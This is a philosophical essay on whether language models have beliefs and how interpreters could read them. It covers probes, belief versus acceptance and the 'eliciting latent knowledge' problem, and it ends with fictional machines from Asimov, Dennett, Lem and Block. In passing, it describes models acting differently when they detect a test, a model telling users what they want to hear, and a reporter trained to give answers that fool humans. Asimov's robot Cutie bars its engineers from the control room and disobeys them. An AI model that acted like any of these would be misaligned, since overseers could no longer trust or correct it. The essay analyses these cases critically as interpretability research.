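*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. A researcher might look for such a state with a detector that estimates how likely the model takes a sentence to be true.

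| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | The detector rates "Paris is in Italy" as true |
| Coherence | Related readings fit together | "The charger is in the store" gets 0.8 and "the charger is not in the store" gets 0.6 |
| Uniformity | The same detector works for every subject | It works for rooms, but its readings are reversed for cities |
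| Use | The state helps to determine what the model does | Editing it changes none of the model's routes or answers |

Accuracy works like Davidson's principle of charity. The researcher starts with questions on which the model is almost certainly right, and can look for mistaken beliefs once the detector works. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking instead whether the detector's readings are reasonable given the training data, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity. They rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

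Researchers can test a detector's accuracy only on settled facts, where it might be tracking expert opinion instead of truth, as with the truth probes. They can test its coherence on open questions too. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, many things besides a machine's beliefs are coherent. What most Westerners believe is roughly coherent, for example, so a detector of Western opinion could pass this test.

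Uniformity is the most debatable condition. A network could mark truth in one direction for rooms and in the opposite direction for cities, and use both marks well. Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as a failure, partly because they want a state that researchers can measure and use to make predictions. A critic could answer that this reason concerns the researchers' convenience, not what the network believes. But the condition has a practical justification, because without it a researcher could fit a new probe to every subject and call the collection a belief detector.

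*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested language models against all four conditions. In large models, linear probes were accurate, and moving the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories, including one on which a state counts as a belief if it does roughly what beliefs do.

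### From concepts to thoughts

The four conditions concern whether a state is a belief. For Chalmers, an interpreter also needs to know which proposition a system represents and what attitude it takes toward that proposition. A list of active concepts doesn't show which proposition is represented, since "kill" and "humans" could belong to "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition doesn't settle the attitude either. A system that represents a war starting might believe that one has started, want one to start, or merely suppose it while working through a plan.

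He proposes *thought logging*, a system that would record another system's attitudes as they change. For the four-room robot, a log might read: "Goal: I am at the charger. Judgment, probability 0.9: if I drive east, I will reach the hall. Goal: I drive east." A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others and which mechanisms were responsible.

No log of a system's beliefs could be complete, because a system that believes the charger is in the store arguably also believes that either the charger is in the store or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the most important attitudes, or only those active at the time, which in a neural network would be in the activations and not in the weights.

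Researchers have built small parts of such a system. Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names in a passage, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name the network had linked to which country. This let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method doesn't need a separate probe for each proposition, but it can only recover propositions made from the names, countries and relations it was designed to look for.

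Goals are harder to log than beliefs. To train a probe for "the charger is in the store", a researcher needs examples where this is true and examples where it is false. To train one for "the robot wants the charger to be in the store", the researcher needs examples of robots that want this and robots that don't, but labelling them requires already knowing what each robot wants, which is what the probe was supposed to detect. Chalmers expects the whole project to take decades.

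### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that even a state that meets conditions like these might not be a belief. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they contrast belief with *acceptance*, which means treating something as settled when acting, whether or not one believes it. A delivery company might tell customers to allow two hours although its records show that most deliveries take one. Its planners accept the two-hour figure when they make promises, but they don't believe that most deliveries take that long.

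A belief should change when the evidence does, but not when only the practical stakes change. An acceptance can change with the stakes alone. A robot that plans as if its battery is nearly empty may believe that it is, or may only accept it.

| What changes | If the robot believes the battery is low | If it only accepts this to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Running out no longer matters, because someone will collect the robot | It still gives a low estimate of the charge | It drops the assumption and uses a higher estimate |
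| A reliable gauge shows that the battery is full | It raises its estimate | It may keep planning for a low battery if running out would be disastrous |

Both states would guide the robot's routes, fit its other assumptions and show up in several subjects, so a probe trained on ordinary trips might detect either one. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin by studying a model's behaviour across many contexts, varying its instructions, its tools, its memory of the conversation and its users' goals.

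They compare this with research on electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Biologists had studied how the fish's nervous systems respond to broad electrical signals. When they later watched the fish hunt, they learned that broad signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced narrow ones. They then tested narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism the earlier experiments had missed.

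The argument shows that a probe tested in one context can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but it doesn't rule out that a probe tested in several contexts could. A researcher could take readings in all four situations that the table implies, with high or low stakes and with or without the gauge, and see whether the stakes or the gauge changes the reading. Friedman and Duede allow that someone might design such a dataset, though they think it would be a research project in itself.

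Behaviour can also be unreliable evidence, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and act differently. A model may therefore respond to a different context from the one the researcher meant to create. Researchers can use the model's activations to check whether a change of context had the intended effect.

Varying the context may also show that the machine has no single belief on the matter. According to *fragmentation* theories, someone can believe different things in different settings, like a person who knows that a shop has closed but still sets out for it from habit. This might describe the model that used an inverse-cube law to solve problems but rejected the same law when checking a text.

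### Doubts about machine belief

The best-known sceptical argument, from Murray Shanahan, starts from training and holds that a basic language model has no real knowledge because underneath it only predicts how a sequence will continue. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it also produced animals that keep track of the truth in some areas, because doing so helped them reproduce.

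Another objection is that text alone can't connect words to things. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. When the other islander describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus can't work out what the words refer to, because it has never seen the objects they talk about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) replies that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Whether it represents the catapult would then depend on its internal states. The objection also doesn't apply in the same way to models that receive images or control robots.

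Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether these amount to beliefs and desires. On most theories, beliefs must combine with desires to produce action. Coding agents that plan, test and revise their work over many steps seem to meet this requirement. But users set the agents' goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and small changes in a prompt can change what they do.

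Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. One reply is that each conversation involves a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different answers. These replies lead to different predictions. If a model knows the truth and tells each user what they want to hear, its internal reading of a claim should stay the same while its answers vary. If each conversation involves a different agent, the reading should vary too.

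Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street doubt that researchers can measure a model's degrees of belief even if it has them. One method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the counts depend on *temperature*, a setting the user controls. At temperature T, the probability of each possible next token becomes proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. If a model gives "store" a probability of 0.7 and "office" 0.3 at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 it answers "store" 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) of the time, or about 84%, even though what it has learned is the same.

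Fixing the temperature at 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of a word isn't the probability of a proposition. The model might divide its probability between "store", "storeroom" and "the south-west room", which all give the same answer. Asking the model to state its confidence produces more text, with the same difficulties. These problems with measuring outputs are a reason to look for degrees of belief in activations instead, as Shai and colleagues did with hidden Markov models.

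Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we can start from ordinary observation instead of theory. People can see that a language model answers questions, and answering a question, they say, takes beliefs and intentions. A sceptic will reply that "answer" has a weaker sense, in which a calculator also answers questions.

### Getting a machine to report what it knows

Even if a machine has beliefs, an interpreter has to express them in human terms. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called one form of this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and includes a predictor, which works out what the vault's cameras will show after any action. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. A person watching the video would think the diamond was safe, but the predictor may represent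 the theft, since it has to predict what the cameras will show.

The owners therefore use cases that people have labelled to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?" The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents about the diamond, or it could learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would give. Both strategies produce correct answers when people can tell what happened. Their answers differ only when people would be fooled, which is when the owners most need the truth.

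Labelling mistakes make this worse. Suppose a trick fooled the human labellers in 100 of 10,000 training cases. A reporter that predicts human opinion would match all 10,000 labels, while one that answers truthfully would match only 9,900, so training would favour the first.

A detector that picks up what most people believe instead of what is true has the same fault. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't fully exclude it, because human opinion is accurate on easy questions, fairly coherent, available for every subject, and useful to a model that writes for people. To catch the fault, researchers need cases where they know the truth but the people providing labels would get it wrong. They can stage such cases by hiding evidence from the labellers, but they can't stage a deception that no human would ever see through.

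Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, such as favouring reporters that need less computation, since predicting a person's opinion might take more work than reading off the answer, but for each remedy they described a situation in which it would fail. Translating the predictor's world model into human terms might be hard if the model contains nothing like a diamond, only some finer description of matter. An agent has a similar problem when it adopts a new physics that doesn't include the things its goals refer to.

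### Whether capable systems share concepts

That gap would be small if capable systems tended to arrive at the same concepts. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that they do, because the structure of the world makes some summaries useful to almost any agent. A gas contains a vast number of molecules, but someone predicting how it will push on a piston needs little more than its temperature, volume and amount. An alien engineer would probably use these quantities too.

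In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *platonic representation hypothesis*. They compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text, using pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the pictures with the most similar activations in the image network. They then counted how many of those pictures' captions were also among the most similar to the original picture's caption in the text network. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

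The highest score was about 0.16, where 1 means complete agreement. If each picture had ten nearest neighbours in a set of a thousand, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. The networks therefore organised the pictures and captions in ways that were clearly related but far from identical.

Language models provide more evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate machinery produced each language. They also describe text-only models whose representations of colour words partly matched how similar the colours look to people. But these models all learned from human writing, in which people had already sorted the world into human concepts. Agreement among them may therefore be weak evidence about a system that learned from other data.

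Networks can solve the same problem in different ways. One network learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock, by placing numbers around a circle and adding angles, while others learned a different method. Networks can also use different concepts from ours. Othello-GPT tracked the board as "mine" and "yours", where researchers had first looked for black and white. The translation was easy once Nanda and colleagues thought of it, so a network's different concepts need not be a permanent barrier to understanding it.

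### Whether a machine could think in untranslatable terms

Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. Such a scheme would have to consist of sentences or beliefs that are largely true but that nobody could express in our language. Davidson held that we can understand truth in another language only through translation. For example, we understand what it is for "es regnet" to be true because we can say that it is true when it is raining. Without translation, nothing shows that a creature's noises are a language, let alone that they say anything true.

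He also rejected the milder claim that parts of another scheme might be untranslatable, because this could not be clearly distinguished from ordinary disagreement. An interpreter has to assume a lot of shared belief to understand anyone. If some sentences still don't fit, the interpreter can say that the speaker has either different concepts or different opinions, and no evidence settles which. *A New Approach to Charity* presents this argument as using the principle of charity against the idea that people could catalogue the same reality in different ways.

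Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument by describing people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could not understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them might use the same argument to conclude that there was nothing to understand. We know that this philosopher would be wrong, and some other being might likewise understand things that we cannot.

Networks further challenge the first part of Davidson's argument, because researchers can tell that a network's internal states work without translating them. We can already read a chess network's moves and count how often it wins. If a state is necessary for those wins, researchers have reason to think it carries information about chess, even if they have no word for what it represents. Davidson could reply that they have begun to translate the state by describing its effects on the board. But a description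 thousands of pages long would not help someone decide whether to trust the machine.

People can also learn new concepts from a machine. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts missing from human games and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the experiment suggests that a concept without a human name can still be taught.

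## What stories and thought experiments show about interpreting machines

Someone who imagines a machine can decide what it represents, while a researcher studying a real network has to find out. Isaac Asimov, Daniel Dennett, Stanisław Lem and Ned Block each imagined machines that raise problems researchers now face with real ones.

### A robot that denied its makers

Asimov's story "Reason", which UNC Charlotte's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* dates to 1941, takes place on a space station that beams the Sun's energy to Earth and other planets. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have just assembled a robot, QT-1 or Cutie, from parts shipped from Earth, and they hope it will run the station without people. Cutie's memory begins a week earlier. Through the windows it has seen blackness and small shining dots, and it knows that the station's beams always go to the same few dots. Powell tells Cutie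 that three billion people live on one of these dots and that he and Donovan built it.

Cutie doesn't believe him and spends two days working out an alternative. The table gives a reconstruction of Cutie's argument, based on the version reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950).

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. I think, so I exist | Cutie's own thinking |
| 2. Something caused me to exist | Its memory has a sudden beginning |
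| 3. I am superior to the humans | It is made of strong metal, wastes almost no energy and never sleeps |
| 4. Nothing can create something superior to itself | Nothing; Cutie calls this self-evident |
| 5. The humans did not make me | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6. My maker is more powerful than I am | Step 4, loosely |
| 7. My maker is the Energy Converter | Everyone on the station serves it |

The first three steps are reasonable if "superior" means what Cutie takes it to mean. Step 4 is false, and *Lessons from Isaac*, a commentary on the stories, points out that Cutie assumes it without argument. Even if step 4 were true, Cutie's maker could be its equal, so step 6 is too strong. Step 7 is even weaker. Cutie assumes that its maker is on the station, and the Converter has never shown any sign that it can think or build.

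*Lessons from Isaac* defends Cutie's initial doubts, because the engineers asked it to accept billions of unseen people and a vast empty space on their word. But their account also made predictions, such as that some of the dots would look like discs through a telescope, and they do. Cutie replies that the telescope enlarges those dots to help aim the beams, and that the extra stars it shows are optical illusions.

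The engineers then assemble another robot in front of Cutie. Cutie is unimpressed because they have only joined parts together, and it believes the Converter, which it calls the Master, made the parts. Both accounts predict that two people can assemble a robot from finished parts, so if Cutie gave the engineers' account a probability of 0.1 before the demonstration, it should still give it 0.1 afterwards. A language model that expects forged news articles is in the same position when someone shows it another article.

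The demonstration supports Powell's original claim, which was only that he and Donovan had put Cutie together from parts. Cutie avoids conceding this by taking "made" to include making the parts. The engineers took the new robot's brain, its most complicated part, ready-made from a sealed container. Watching a factory build a brain from raw materials would be much better evidence, but the factory is on Earth. Powell appeals instead to the books in the station's library, but Cutie says the Master created them for humans, who can't reason and need a story about where they came from.

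UNC Charlotte reads the story as a dispute between a rationalist robot, which trusts deduction from assumptions, and two empiricists, who trust observation. Powell similarly complains that logic can prove anything if one picks the right postulates. But Cutie does use observations, including those behind step 3. Its mistake is letting no observation count against step 4.

### When Cutie's mistake would matter

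Cutie bars the engineers from the control room just before a storm of electrons hits the beam to Earth. A deviation of a hundredth of a "millisecond of arc", in Asimov's units, could destroy hundreds of square miles. Cutie keeps the beam within a hundredth of that. When Powell congratulates it on keeping the beam in focus, it doesn't know what he means, because it believes it only kept the dials balanced, as the Master wished. Powell decides that Cutie's beliefs make no difference and suggests sending new robots to learn both the job and the religion from Cutie.

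He is right as long as balanced dials mean that the beam is on target. If a gauge broke and showed a balanced reading while the beam pointed at a city, an engineer who knew about Earth would have a reason to check it against other instruments, but Cutie would not. If the receiving station on Earth caught fire and its staff radioed a request to shut off the beam, Cutie would probably treat the message as another human delusion. Cutie's success in the storm is no evidence of how it would handle these situations, because in the storm a true picture of the world and a false one would have led to the same actions.

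Powell explains Cutie's behaviour with the Laws of Robotics, which engineers build into every robot in Asimov's stories. The First Law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and it overrides the Second, which requires obedience. Cutie can control the beam better than the engineers can, so it must disobey them to protect people on Earth, whether or not it knows this is the reason.

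If Cutie has a hidden concern for the people on Earth, some part of it must represent them, even though Cutie says they don't exist. A simpler explanation is that the station's designers chose the dials so that balancing them would protect Earth, and Cutie just balances them. The broken gauge could distinguish these explanations if another instrument showed Cutie where the beam was going. If Cutie had the hidden concern, it would move the beam away from the city, perhaps giving a religious reason. If it cared only about the dials, it would leave the beam where it was.

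*Lessons from Isaac* finds other problems with Powell's explanation. The station's simpler robots also obey Cutie instead of the engineers, and they seem unlikely to have worked out that this would save lives. Cutie also lets the engineers leave, although it believes they will die. This is hard to reconcile with even an unconscious First Law, unless the hidden part of Cutie knows they will be safe. Another of the commentary's objections is that if a robot's safety depends on rules it doesn't know about, nothing else will protect people when those rules fail.

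### Three robots and a bomb

Cutie, the robot in Asimov's "Reason" (1941), draws the wrong conclusions from what it sees. The robots in Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) know the relevant facts but can't use them in time.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not infer that the bomb will come along.

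Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, that works out the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

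Dennett uses the robots to introduce the *frame problem*, a name that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had given to a narrower difficulty in logic. A program that plans by deduction needs rules for what an action changes and what it leaves alone. If a blue block moves, the program can't conclude that the block is still blue without a rule that moving a block doesn't change its color. With 20 kinds of action and 50 properties, it could need up to 1,000 such rules. A single rule that blue things stay blue would be false, because someone might paint them.

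Logicians later found compact solutions to this narrow problem. In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed giving each property one rule that lists everything that can change it:

x is blue after action a if and only if a paints x blue, or x was blue before and a does not paint it another colour.

The example then needs only 50 rules. But someone has to make each list complete. A rule for location that mentions moving an object, but not moving what it rests on, would lead to R1's mistake.

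The broader problem is how an agent finds the few facts that matter among everything it knows. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes the task as explaining, without magic, how a system can be sensitive to "context-dependent relevance". Better predictions alone would not solve the problem. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the correct probability of every effect of its actions. It would know that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997, but also that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864 and that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996. It would still have to pick out the fact about the bomb before time ran out.

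Marvin Minsky observed that extra rules about relevance don't help a purely deductive program, because new rules can only add to what it can prove. He and Roger Schank instead proposed giving machines stereotypes of common situations to direct their attention to what usually matters. Dennett thought such machines would do well until something unusual happened, and would then behave like insects following a fixed routine.

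Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) discusses Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars's different proposal, which is based on global workspace theory. Specialised processes work in parallel, each looking for what matters in its own area. In R1D1, a process that deals with explosives could add information about the bomb to the workspace without any process having to consider the walls. But several processes may compete for the workspace at once, and whatever selects between them also has to determine what is relevant.

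### How far present systems have solved the frame problem

Language models don't get stuck the way R1D1 and R2D1 did. A transformer's attention combines information from all the earlier tokens, using weights set in training, so "bomb" can affect the plan without the model first proving anything about the walls. A model that writes out its reasoning can still spend too long on details, but it doesn't have to work through every implication before it acts.

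The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose argument Wheeler examines, held that the frame problem arises partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. Researchers have since found representations that guide behaviour in networks that choose their moves promptly, such as Othello-GPT. The frame problem may instead have come from storing knowledge as separate sentences and searching it by deduction. Dreyfus's defenders could answer that a network's activations are very different from the representations he criticised.

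Dennett's wagon story would be a poor test of whether a language model can judge relevance, because it is famous and probably in the model's training text. Dennett suggests changing the situation instead. A robot that makes sandwiches should change its plan if told the turkey is poisoned, and should be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf. *CivWorldBench*, which tests forecasts in a strategy game, also included changes that didn't matter. The language models avoided the delay that stopped Dennett's second and third robots, but they over-reacted to these irrelevant changes.

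Expecting perfect judgement from an agent would be unfair, since people also overlook obvious obstacles when they plan to move a piano. Dennett notes that people manage partly by checking their progress as they go. Coding agents do something similar when they run tests after each change, which could save them from a mistake like R1's if the tests reveal it before it does harm.

### Simulated beings who argue about their maker

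Stanisław Lem's "Non Serviam" (1971) is a review of an imaginary book. The book's author, Professor Dobb, creates conscious beings called *personoids* inside a computer. They have language and emotions but no bodies, and their world is purely mathematical. The programmer decides how many dimensions it has. A four-dimensional cube can't exist in our world, but anything the personoids' mathematics allows can be real for them.

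The personoids wonder where they came from and whether someone made them. In the debate that gives "Non Serviam" its title, Latin for "I will not serve", one of them considers what they would owe a maker. It reasons that an all-powerful maker could have made its own existence certain, so a maker that did not must have either thought certainty unnecessary or been unable to provide it. The personoid concludes that they should serve only themselves.

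*Personetics* (2005), a blog post, quotes Dobb on his powers as the personoids' maker. He can enlarge their world, speed up its time or delete them, but he doesn't think this means they owe him anything. He and the personoid therefore agree on this, although only Dobb knows that the maker exists.

The personoids can learn the rules of their world from inside it and imagine worlds with other rules. They can't learn that their world runs on transistors, because the same program on different hardware would give them the same experiences. If Dobb never intervenes, they also can't tell whether their world has a maker or has always followed the same rules by itself. The probability each personoid gives to a maker then depends entirely on the probability it started with, as Cutie's did after the second robot.

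Dobb could give the personoids better evidence by running a copy of the program ahead of the original and telling them about a hundred events that nobody inside could predict. Correct predictions would show that someone has access to the workings of the world, though that person might be a technician and not the maker.

The personoids' interests also affect what they find. Much of their world is undetermined until they explore it, and whatever they investigate first takes shape first. Lem compares them to people who begin by studying mechanics and come to see the universe as a clock, a picture that is inexact but useful for a long time. Two groups of personoids could therefore develop different but workable pictures of their world. Another scholar in the story infers that the personoids can't distinguish what they perceive from what causes them to perceive it. Dobb replies that their maker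 can see that the things they perceive exist in the computer independently of them.

Dobb has more access to the personoids than any scientist has to a human brain. A probe in the computer shows each mind as a cloud of connected processes, whose centre he can locate with some effort. He can follow their debates mainly because the programmers gave them a small vocabulary and a grammar to start with. Letting them develop their own language would take about twelve years even at the computer's top speed, and Dobb expects people could not understand the result. People outside the computer don't share a world with the personoids, the way codebreakers usually do with the people who wrote the code.

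Dobb may be too pessimistic about this. Quine's translator can see the rabbit but not what happens in the speaker's head, whereas Dobb can record the whole state of the personoids' world whenever one of them speaks. He can also change that state and see which words change. He would still need to find the right way to describe the state, as researchers did when they described Othello pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". He also accepts that even a full record would not let people understand what the personoids feel.

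### A table that can hold a conversation

Dobb's probe at least detects activity inside the personoids. Blockhead, the machine in Block's 1981 thought experiment, has almost no internal processing, because it only looks up text. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could take place in an hour of typing and kept only those in which the machine's side is sensible. When a person types A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and types the next line, B. If the person answers C, it finds one that begins A, B, C and types the line after that.

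Nobody could build this table. If a conversation has 2,000 characters, with an average of only two sensible choices for each, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10⁶⁰², while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block only needed the table to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just a disposition to respond sensibly. The table would respond sensibly, but all the intelligence seems to belong to its programmers.

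The table contains a world model under the broad definition, which counts any information about the environment and how it changes. Suppose the programmers knew the four-room building. The table's answer to a question about driving east from the kitchen would be that the robot reaches the hall nine times in ten. By asking about every room and direction, an outsider could recover the whole transition function, much as the recovery theorem allows with bets.

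The definition concerns what information an agent contains, not whether the agent thinks or believes anything, so a table can have a world model without thinking. Some readers will still reject the definition, and they might say that a term that applies even to a table can't explain anything about thinking. The example is more of a problem for a simple version of the intentional stance, which would attribute beliefs to the table because treating it as a believer predicts its replies so well.

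Under this definition, knowing that an agent has a world model doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave after a change. If someone edits one stored conversation in the table so that the charger is in the office instead of the store, all the other conversations still give the old directions. By contrast, swapping "France" for "China" in a language model's activations could change several related answers together. An outsider who wants to correct a machine's mistakes needs to know whether it is more like the table or the language model.

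Li and colleagues' stricter definition excludes the table, because it requires the internal state to reveal something that can't be read as easily from the input. During a conversation, the only thing that changes inside Block's machine is its place in the table. The conversation so far determines that place, so reading the machine's state reveals nothing that the transcript doesn't. The broad definition is useful for identifying what an outsider could learn about the environment from the machine, and the strict one for judging whether the machine has worked anything out.

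### Fiction as evidence

A single coherent example can refute a general claim. If Cutie is possible, an agent can do a job well while being wrong about what the job is for, and if Block's machine is possible, good conversation doesn't guarantee reasoning. Examples can also expose unnoticed assumptions. People planning a midnight snack don't think about whether the turkey will move with the plate, but Dennett points out that a robot's designers have to.

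An invented example that seems coherent may not be, because a storyteller can leave out the difficult parts. Asimov never explains how a robot could protect people on Earth without being aware that they exist. Invented cases also can't show how common something is. *Lessons from Isaac* describes Cutie's turn to worship as a narrative device, probably meant to touch on religious extremism. UNC Charlotte suggests reading Asimov's robots as people. Neither reading gives us reason to expect that real robots will often reject the truth about their makers.

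A more serious objection is that writers can stipulate what their machines know and want, which anyone interpreting a real machine has to discover. Dennett says that R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon. Someone watching R1 leave the room with the bomb could not tell whether it had failed to see the bomb, had seen it and missed the implication, or wanted to be blown up. Dennett makes a similar complaint about philosophers who explain behaviour by the meanings of ideas. They say a child avoids the cookie jar because the idea of cookies has become linked to the idea of pain, but don't explain how anything in the child's head could have that meaning and that effect. He compares them to people who explain a magic trick by saying that the magician only appears to saw the assistant in half. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy agreed that understanding the mind requires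 thinking about actual mechanisms, though he did not think philosophers had to write programs.

The objection matters less for Block, who needs to stipulate how his machine works to ask what follows. Asimov is an intermediate case. He tells "Reason" mostly from the engineers' side, so readers have to judge Cutie by what it says and does. They might wonder whether it invented the Master as an excuse to take over the station. But in the next story in *I, Robot*, Powell remarks that robots can't knowingly lie. Anyone who could rely on that would find Cutie much easier to interpret than a real machine.

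Researchers can build some of these cases as experiments. They could train one controller only to keep a set of dials balanced, and another to keep a simulated beam on its target using the same dials and a camera. Both would do well until someone broke a dial. Before that happened, interpreters who didn't know which controller was which could try to tell them apart from their activations.
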